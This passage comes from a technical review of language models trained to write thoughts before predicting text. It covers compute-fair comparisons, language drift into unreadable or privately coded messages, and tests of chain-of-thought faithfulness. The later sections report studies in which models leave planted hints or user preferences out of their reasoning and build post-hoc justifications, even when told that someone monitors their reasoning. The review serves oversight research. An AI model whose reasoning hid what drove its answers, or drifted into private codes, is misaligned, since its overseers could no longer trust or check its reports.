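*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses a more careful design for synthetic text in general. It compares a model trained partly on synthetic text with one trained on the real text repeated 20 times, and with one trained on as many different documents as the budget allows. All three train on the same number of tokens, 200 billion in one setting and a trillion in another. But this count leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. A paper that reports the gain from a single model should include that compute, though there is a case for leaving it out when a developer reuses one augmented corpus to train many models.

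Judging can take more compute than generating. In the quality experiments of Tan and colleagues, a judge compares every pair of candidate continuations five times. Eight candidates would require 140 verdicts on 28 pairs, each verdict with its own written reasoning, to score eight passages of 128 tokens. The team also had to train the smaller of its two judges first, on 64 GPUs for 500 steps.

### A fair test

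No group outside NVIDIA appears to have published a compute-matched test of RLP. Tang, Fang and colleagues came closest to such a test for RPT, and ordinary training performed better in their comparison.

Other experiments show why the budget has to include every stage of training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies models that train on synthetic data before they see any natural language. This extra stage can improve the model when its computation is added on top of training on a fixed amount of natural text. But when both stages had to share the same compute budget and natural text was scarce, any amount of synthetic data made predictions on new text worse.

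*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two recipes for training a 124-million-parameter model from scratch. One runs pretraining, training on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning in order, and the other mixes them. The compute budget covers all three stages. For each budget, the paper plots the best accuracy each recipe reached in any tested configuration, so neither is judged on one lucky or unlucky setting. It also reports how often a model solved a problem at least once in 16 tries. The mixed recipe did better on both measures. The rewards came from puzzles with checkable answers, but the same accounting would work just as well for testing whether thoughts improve text prediction.

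Applying this design to RLP would require at least three compute budgets, because the curves for thinking and for ordinary training may cross. The starting model should also vary, because a result from a late checkpoint may not hold for an early one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the reward of chess models rises during reinforcement learning at a rate roughly proportional to the number of pretraining tokens.

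At each budget, continued pretraining should get its own search over learning rates, batch sizes and text mixtures, with as many trials as RLP gets. A second baseline should add a short supervised stage that teaches only the thinking format, and the compute for that stage should count toward the budget. If that baseline matched RLP, the reward for predicting text would have added little beyond teaching the model to think before answering.

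All the models should answer the same questions using the same prompts, with and without worked examples, and should be forced to answer at several token limits. The researchers should repeat the tests after giving every model the same further training, since people use these models after such training.

A lead of 5 points is far larger than the spread between RLP's runs with different slow copies, so repeating each run with different random seeds matters less there. The leads of 2 or 3 points that remain after later training would need at least two or three seeds per method, and the report should give every run's score instead of only the best one.

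## Do the thoughts stay readable?

The accuracy and compute comparisons so far don't depend on whether a person can understand a model's thoughts, and neither does the training. Quiet-STaR, RPT and RLP reward a thought only for its effect on the prediction that follows. A garbled string earns the same reward as an English sentence if it makes the true token equally likely. When this kind of training moves a model's generated text away from ordinary language, the change is called *language drift*.

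In the proof about odd numbers, the thought "One of k and k + 1 is even" raised the probability of 8 to 0.80. Suppose the model sometimes writes "k k + 1 even even" instead, and this raises the probability to 0.85. The log-likelihoods are −0.22 and −0.16, so in a group of two the garbled thought gets an advantage of +0.03. That is small, but if it recurs at thousands of similar positions, the model will write the garbled version more and more often. A policy gradient can only reinforce text that the model samples, so drift would more plausibly start with a dropped article or a repeated word than with a sudden jump from English to gibberish.

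### Two translators and a message in between

Researchers first saw this problem in models that communicate with each other. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, cite a 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues. The agents had learned from human language, but their messages diverged from it once they were trained with a reward for the task.

Lee and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the methods here, because its reward is a log-likelihood. One small model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. The English writer learned through REINFORCE, with the reward

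log p(true German sentence | English message)

The German writer learned by ordinary next-token training on the messages it received. The English message therefore had much the same role as a thought, and the reward did not require it to be English.

Lee and colleagues measured both translations with BLEU, which scores how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one, up to 100. The more the English score falls, the further the messages have drifted.

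| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model trained further | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German writer only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for matching an image | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, plus a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Most of the improvement in German came from training only the German writer, which left the messages unchanged. Letting the messages change raised the German score by another 2 points but lowered the English score by almost 15. The English writer also tended to repeat the same token because nothing in its training discouraged this, so the team capped the length of its messages.

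The extra rewards restored much of the lost English and also improved the German, so keeping the messages readable did not hurt translation in this task. The reward for likely English was the message's log-likelihood under a separate language model. It helped more when that model had been trained on image captions, the kind of text being translated. The image reward measured how well the message matched a picture of the scene.

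A made-up example from the same paper shows why the team wanted both rewards. The intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". An agent with no constraints might send "floopy globber". An agent rewarded only for likely English might send "democracy is a political system", a fluent but unrelated message that the image reward rules out.

The pressure to drift was probably stronger there than it is for thoughts, because the German writer never saw the French and had to rely entirely on the message. A model that writes a thought while reading a document can still see the document.

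### Three ways to drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) calls the loss of grammar and fluency *structural drift* and measures it by the message's log-probability under a pretrained language model. When the researchers fine-tuned an image-captioning model on the reward alone, it produced no grammatical sentences. A version that combined the reward with the original training objective did much better, though it occasionally repeated a word.

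*Semantic drift* leaves the sentences intact but changes what they mean. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) also describes *pragmatic drift*, in which the sender and receiver adapt to each other until they interpret a message differently from a human reader. In the proof, the model could gradually come to use "One of k and k + 1 is even" as a signal for "the next number is 8", even in text that doesn't mention consecutive integers, and a reader would notice nothing wrong with the sentence.

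Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later proposed another remedy in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They periodically copy the model, train the copy on the task, and then train the original to imitate the copy's messages. In a toy game and a translation game, this reduced drift and improved the task score without any outside language model.

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied agents in a strategy game where one model writes instructions and another carries them out. Training on many tasks at once reduced semantic drift, and they proved that it eliminates drift in a well-studied family of simpler signalling games. A private code that suits one task tends to fail on the others. Ordinary text covers many topics, so by the same logic a model trained on web pages should be less prone to private meanings than one trained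 only on competition maths. Nobody has tested this for predictive thoughts.

### What holds the thoughts in place

Quiet-STaR's training objective has no term for readability. Zelikman and colleagues still expect its thoughts to be "at least partially understandable" because the model learned from human language. RPT and RLP also rely on starting with a model trained on human language. Dong and colleagues started with a model that already wrote long reasoning in English, so RPT's thoughts would have had to change more to become unreadable.

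The published runs also changed their models' parameters only slightly. Quiet-STaR, RPT and RLP all use a learning rate of one millionth, so 100 steps of Quiet-STaR can shift a parameter by about 0.0001, and RPT's 1,000 steps by about 0.001 if its optimiser behaves like Quiet-STaR's. Lee and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.001, which could shift a parameter by about 0.001 in a single step. Their networks were tiny, so the comparison is rough, but the larger steps may explain why drift appeared so quickly.

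These restraints weaken as training goes on. A small learning rate slows the model's changes but doesn't limit how large they can become, and the starting model's influence fades because nothing in the objectives keeps the thoughts close to what that model would write. A run a hundred times longer could produce quite different thoughts.

Finally, using the same network to write the thoughts and make the predictions helps keep the thoughts readable. However long training lasts, if it damaged the network's general command of English, the network would predict English documents less well and its rewards would fall. Quiet-STaR's next-token loss also helps protect that command of English.

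But sharing a network does more to keep the model's document text readable than its thoughts. Markers or a prompt distinguish thoughts from other text, so the model could learn one style for thoughts and keep another for everything else. Sharing a network may even encourage pragmatic drift, since each update changes both how the model writes thoughts and how it uses them.

Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the thoughts remain readable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that RLP avoids the drift seen in other reinforcement learning because its reward is the log-likelihood of real text. As support, they report that perplexity on ordinary documents fell from 2.91 to 2.36 on Nemotron-CrossThink. But perplexity measures only how well the model predicts documents. In the translation experiment, predictions of the German also improved while the English deteriorated badly.

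### The thoughts that researchers printed

Quiet-STaR's thought about magnesium begins with a stray "1 --", which adds nothing a reader can identify. It continues "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is", followed by an unfinished equation. A chemist would understand this part, though the equation isn't balanced as written.

In another example, from a page on proving that two sets are equal, the model generates the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult" after "The first of these tends to". The page then uses the phrase "trickiest for students". The thought is readable because it is close to a draft of what comes next. Zelikman and colleagues note that the most useful thoughts are sometimes near-continuations like this one. Predictive rewards may therefore favour ordinary language to some extent, because text that resembles the document makes the document's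 words more likely.

Zelikman and colleagues chose these examples from thoughts that had helped. In their re-run, Huang and colleagues found a less flattering example just before an answer, "Q: The", which is made of English words but gives a reader no information.

Scoring thoughts on more than two true tokens didn't improve accuracy, but the thoughts looked more coherent to the Quiet-STaR researchers. They based this on impressions, and call for better ways to evaluate the quality of generated thoughts. A plausible reason for the added coherence is that a fragment can be enough to hint at one word, while a thought has to contain more of the meaning to help with several. A team tuning only for accuracy would have had no reason to score the extra tokens.

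RPT's thoughts are much longer. The one about "we can go over some" covers likely next words, then whether a new paragraph is starting and whether the next word begins with a space. Another, about a page on comparing fractions, tries 18 × 24, continues with "That doesn't make sense", tries other fractions, and arrives at "4". Each sentence is easy to read, though both thoughts wander a good deal. Dong and colleagues shortened these examples for print, so the examples don't show whether the omitted parts are equally readable.

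The same team counted keywords in 200 responses from the RPT model predicting tokens and 200 from its starting model solving problems.

| Pattern | Some of the keywords | Difference in the RPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "probably", "something like" | 161.8% more |
| Deduction | "conclude", "finally", "logically" | 26.2% more |
| Breakdown | "break down" | Less |

Dong and colleagues see this as a sign that predicting tokens brings out a different kind of reasoning. But the two models had different tasks, and anyone guessing the next word of a document will write "probably" more often than someone solving an equation. The counts show that the RPT model still used English reasoning vocabulary, but not whether the sentences around those words made sense.

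For RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them consistently grammatical and relevant. In their printed example, about the ornament competition, the model writes that the article is "outlining contest logistics" and that the next sentence will probably add a detail such as what the winners receive. Because the sample was random, this is the best direct evidence of readability for any of the three methods. But the sample is small, and even if all 50 thoughts were readable, as many as 6% of the model's thoughts could plausibly be unreadable. The readers had also developed the method, and they report no comparison with thoughts from before training.

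In the reported cases where thoughts deteriorated under predictive rewards, they mostly became short and formulaic. Tang, Fang and colleagues' model settled into using templates, and Xing and colleagues' model copied out a sentence with the gap filled in. The thoughts stayed readable in both cases but had little content.

### The price of a penalty

The usual tool against drift is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each token of a thought, it compares the model's probabilities p with those of a fixed reference model, q, and computes

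KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

over the whole vocabulary. Training then subtracts this amount, multiplied by a weight β, from what it is trying to maximise. If both models agree, the penalty is zero. If the model gives an odd word a probability of 0.5 where the reference gives it 0.01, and the rest goes to one other word, the divergence is about 1.61.

Dong and colleagues set the weight to zero for RPT. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried two small values on Qwen3-1.7B before doing the same for RLP:

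| Weight β | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.12 | 30.15 | 42.17 |
| 0.0001 | 75.86 | 31.58 | 41.35 |
| 0.001 | 74.30 | 30.80 | 41.44 |

They concluded that the penalty doesn't help. It also used more memory and slowed each step. But the overall drop of 0.7 to 0.8 points is about the size of the spread between RLP runs that differed only in the slow copy, and a penalty ten times heavier didn't lower performance further. The steady fall on GSM8K is the main hint that the penalty really hurts performance.

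They judged the penalty only by accuracy and didn't report how it affected the thoughts. A developer who wanted readable thoughts might accept losing less than a point of accuracy to get them. But these results don't establish that the penalty would make thoughts readable, because at β = 0.001 the penalty for the odd word in the example is only 0.0016, far less than the difference in reward between a good thought and a bad one.

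### Models that did become hard to read

DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its large model R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers without first seeing worked examples, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the later R1, DeepSeek began with supervised training on readable reasoning. It also rewarded the model for keeping its thoughts in one language, and reported that this slightly lowered performance.

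How far this carries over depends on the method. RPT is the most similar because its reward depends only on whether the final guess is right, not on whether the middle of a long thought stays in English. Quiet-STaR is the least similar because its short thoughts sit directly before the document's own words, and switching to another language would usually make those words less likely. RLP falls between the two because its thoughts are long but their reward comes from the probability of real text.

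### How to settle it

A useful test would track the perplexity of the thoughts throughout a training run. At regular checkpoints, the model would write 1,000 thoughts at the same held-out positions, and the researchers would compute their perplexity under a frozen copy of the original model. This would add little computation for RLP, which already generates 8,192 thoughts in a single training step.

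Perplexity would catch structural drift but could miss other problems. "Democracy is a political system" would score well, and so would a thought that repeats one word, because repetition is easy to predict. People would also need to read the thoughts next to the text they were meant to help with, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. A language model could rate more of the thoughts, but the researchers would need to check its ratings against the human ones, because the judges in Tan and colleagues' experiments were unreliable at spotting false claims.

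Researchers could also test whether thoughts have acquired private meanings by having the frozen original model read the trained model's thoughts and predict the same tokens. If a thought helps the trained model much more than the original, the two may now interpret it differently, or the trained model may simply have become better at using thoughts. Human readers could help distinguish these explanations by guessing what each thought implies about the next words.

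| What happens to the thoughts | Perplexity under the original model | Human ratings | Help to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay readable | Steady | Steady | Steady or rising |
| Their grammar breaks down | Rises | Fall | Probably falls |
| Fluent sentences acquire private meanings | Steady | Fluency steady, relevance may fall | Falls |
| They turn into repetition | Falls | Fall | Depends on what they repeat |

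The original model was not trained on Quiet-STaR's start and end markers, so the researchers would have to replace them with ordinary punctuation. They should also run each method with and without a KL penalty strong enough to have an effect. The runs should continue well past the 1,000 steps of RPT's main run, because drift could take longer to appear at a learning rate of one millionth.

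## Do the thoughts show how the prediction was made?

A person can understand a thought and still not know how the model made its prediction. A thought is *useful* if it makes the document's real continuation more likely, *legible* if a person can understand it, and *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the prediction.

The proof about odd numbers shows that a thought can have one of these properties and lack another. "k k + 1 even even" is useful, because it raised the probability of 8 to 0.85, but it is barely legible. "One of k and k + 1 is even" is legible, but it isn't faithful if the model only reacts to the word "even" and never uses the argument. "There is a factor of 4 in front" may be faithful, if that factor is why the model then expected 4, but it isn't useful because the document continues with 8.

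A predictive reward measures only how much a thought helps prediction. If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.20 without a thought, RLP's formula gives the garbled thought a reward of +1.45 and the honest but misleading one −0.69. Zelikman and colleagues write that it is "impossible to know" whether the reasoning their model expresses matches its internal processing, and that it is unclear what the thoughts should be used for beyond improving predictions.

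### Why the reward might favour faithful thoughts

Even so, the reward may favour faithfulness to some extent. Quiet-STaR and RLP compare each thought with others at the same position. If the model ignored its thoughts, they would all lead to the same prediction and the update would be zero. Training can therefore reinforce a thought only if it led to a better prediction than the others did, which means the thought affected the prediction. A justification for a decision the model has already made needn't have any such effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews supporting research, which finds that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

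The argument is weaker for RPT, because a thought that merely repeats a guess the model already favoured can earn the full reward.

Even in Quiet-STaR and RLP, a thought can affect a prediction without describing how the model made it. The word "even" might just be a cue that 8 comes next, or the thought's tokens might let the network do extra computation unrelated to their meaning. A thought can also be a rough draft of the next words, like the one Quiet-STaR's model wrote before "trickiest for students". That draft gives no reason for expecting the first half of the proof to be harder, because the reason lies in whatever led the model to write the draft.

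*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides evidence that a model can make such decisions before it writes its reasoning. A simple probe could read a model's final answer from its hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equal pushes in unrelated directions, so the model was using this information. If the same happens in the proof, the model may already favour 8 when it starts its thought, and the thought would only strengthen that preference without explaining it.

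Quiet-STaR's mixing head blends a prediction made with the thought and one made without it. If the thought has a weight of 0.25, most of the final prediction comes from the run without the thought. Even a perfectly faithful thought could then explain only how it changed the prediction.

### Testing a thought by damaging it

Researchers can't read a model's reasoning directly, but they can change a thought and see what happens to the prediction. The table applies the standard tests to the proof, with invented probabilities of 8 for three models that use the same thought differently.

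| What follows "divisible by" | Model that uses the argument | Model that reacts to "even" | Model that uses the extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Original: "One of k and k + 1 is even" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cut short: "One of k and" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Error: "Neither k nor k + 1 is even" | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase: "2 divides k or its neighbour" | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
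| Filler: a row of dots of the same length | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The original thought helps all three models equally, so a predictive reward can't distinguish between them. Only the first model's thought explains its prediction. The second model fails when the thought is reworded but is barely affected when its meaning is reversed. The third predicts just as well when the thought is replaced with dots.

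In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model trained to act as a helpful assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of reasoning per question, which averaged about four sentences each.

They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model could mostly answer those questions without reasoning, so its reasoning there probably accompanied an answer that was already fixed.

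The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%. The original model then worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Its answer depended on the written steps.

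In the paraphrase test, a model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the gains didn't depend on information hidden in the phrasing. Rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of reasoning, didn't improve accuracy. This result applies only to the model tested, since others have learned to use dots for computation.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. A larger model can answer more questions without reasoning, so it may depend less on what it writes. Predictive thoughts may therefore become less reliable as explanations when they are scaled up to larger models.

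Passing every test still wouldn't prove that a thought is faithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that they cannot independently observe the model's real reasoning, so each test can only rule out one way of being unfaithful. Failing a test can also be ambiguous. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that answers stay the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already has a strong belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning is more common when its belief is weak. After "the person is run-", a thought about the word "running" could correctly report what the model expects without changing its prediction.

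### Applying the tests to ordinary text

The same tests would work on document predictions with two adjustments. Researchers could detect much smaller effects by measuring changes in log-likelihood instead of counting changed answers. They would also need to look at the probabilities of other tokens, because a thought might change those without changing the probability of the true token.

A draft of the next sentence helps partly because it uses the document's own vocabulary, so rewording it in the paraphrase test would reduce the benefit even if the model had no private code. Researchers could compare the loss on ordinary connecting words with the loss on the words that state the author's claim. In the proof, a rewording that lowered the probability of "Hence" but not of 8 would not suggest a private code.

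Zelikman and colleagues ran only the deletion test, in which most predictions barely changed. The thoughts therefore can't explain most of the predictions, because the model would have made nearly the same ones without them. The Quiet-STaR paper doesn't report cutting the thoughts short, inserting errors into them, paraphrasing them or replacing them with filler, so it can't show which of the three models in the table Quiet-STaR most resembles.

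RLP's reward formula also contains a deletion test, because it subtracts the log-likelihood without a thought. But this gives one number for a thought of up to 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't show which sentences mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a more detailed approach, which resamples a model's reasoning from different points to find where its answer changes. This approach would suit RLP, which already generates 16 thoughts per position. If the probability of the true token hardly varied when the model rewrote everything after the second sentence, the content of those later sentences would have little effect on the prediction.

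*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) reports a related experiment on Wikipedia articles. The model reads 200 tokens of an article, writes up to 50 tokens of reasoning and predicts the next 100 tokens of the article. The "Markovian" version must predict from its reasoning alone, while a comparison model can also use the article. The researchers then damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting parts or replacing characters, and measured the drop in log-likelihood on 1,024 held-out examples for each kind and degree of damage. The drop was larger for the Markovian model, especially after deletions and character replacements, so it depended more on intact reasoning.

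When the article is hidden, the model has to rely on the reasoning to predict the continuation. That doesn't make the reasoning an explanation of the prediction, because a 50-token summary or a draft of the continuation would also pass on information from the article. This dependence may even encourage language drift, as a similar one probably did in Lee and colleagues' translation experiment.

### How often reasoning models leave out an influence

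Another kind of test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, cited a Stanford professor, and another was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer.

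Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hint types, it ranged from 35.5% for the claim that the model had chosen that answer before to 79.4% for the stolen answer key.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The hints were also more explicit than those in earlier work, which Young thinks may have raised the rates.

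In a similar set of 10,506 cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% of responses mentioned the hint in the private reasoning but not in the visible answer, while 0.5% mentioned it only in the visible answer. This is mildly encouraging for anyone inspecting private thoughts, but a keyword match shows only that the text mentions the hint, not that it describes the hint as influencing the answer.

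Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. They either summarized the preference or left the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history, and they put this information either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

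The inferred preferences are the closest match to ordinary text. The style and layout of a web page, and the kind of site it comes from, influence predictions, but the text rarely describes them. If models mention such influences least, a thought about a web page may omit much of what shaped the prediction.

Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also appears without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 frontier models and found that they often produced arguments to support an answer they were already biased towards. In one example, a model switched arguments so that it could answer No to two versions of a question. Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls, but the researchers think several lines of evidence favour bias as the explanation.

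All these models had learned to reason by training on questions and other tasks, so the rates could be better or worse in models that learned to think by predicting documents. Lanham and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models with only ordinary pretraining may rely more on text they have written themselves, because they learned to continue text plausibly rather than to please human judges.

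A short thought also shouldn't have to list everything that influenced the prediction. A 12-token thought has no room for such a list, and the model also reads the document directly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint. It takes cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, replaces the reasoning with a single "...", and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This definition is too generous, because text that merely cues the answer without explaining it would pass. But it correctly distinguishes reasoning that omits an influence from reasoning that has no effect. At most, readers can reasonably expect a predictive thought to explain the change it caused.

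### Thoughts written by a generator that knew the ending

Ruan and colleagues wrote thoughts into a corpus in advance, using a generator that could already see the text it was explaining. Its thoughts therefore can't show how it made a prediction, and they aren't a record of what the text's author was thinking. They are arguments for a conclusion the generator had already seen, which fits the definition of *post-hoc reasoning* in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), where a model constructs its steps afterwards to justify a predetermined answer.

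Such an argument can still be correct. The thought about principal component analysis, for example, is sound mathematics. But training on millions of thoughts that always reach the right ending gives a model few examples of failing to decide between two continuations or abandoning a promising idea. The trained model has to write its own thoughts without access to the ending. It could pick a likely ending from the earlier text and then produce the confident argument that usually accompanies it, so that the thought reads like a derivation even though the choice came first.

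Half of Ruan and colleagues' training examples place the thought after the text it explains, so they teach the model to explain text it has already seen. One special marker introduces thoughts that come before their text, and another introduces thoughts that come after. The markers may keep the two habits separate, but a single network learns both. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats the general problem as worth correcting, because explanations that only justify a fixed answer can mislead people who use them to evaluate models or train new ones.

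However, a model that has learned to rely heavily on such thoughts would probably do well on the tests that cut thoughts short or insert errors. Its thoughts could determine the prediction and still leave out why it favoured that ending when it began to write.

An experiment could separate these two effects. Researchers would train one model on thoughts from a generator that sees the ending, and another on thoughts from the same generator when it sees only the earlier text, as Xu and colleagues did for single words. They would then use a probe like the one in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* to measure how well each model's hidden states predict its continuation before it writes a thought. If the probe predicted the continuation much better in the first model, training on after-the-fact thoughts would have taught that model to choose a continuation first and then write a thought to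 justify it. Inserting errors into the thoughts would show whether they could still change the continuation.
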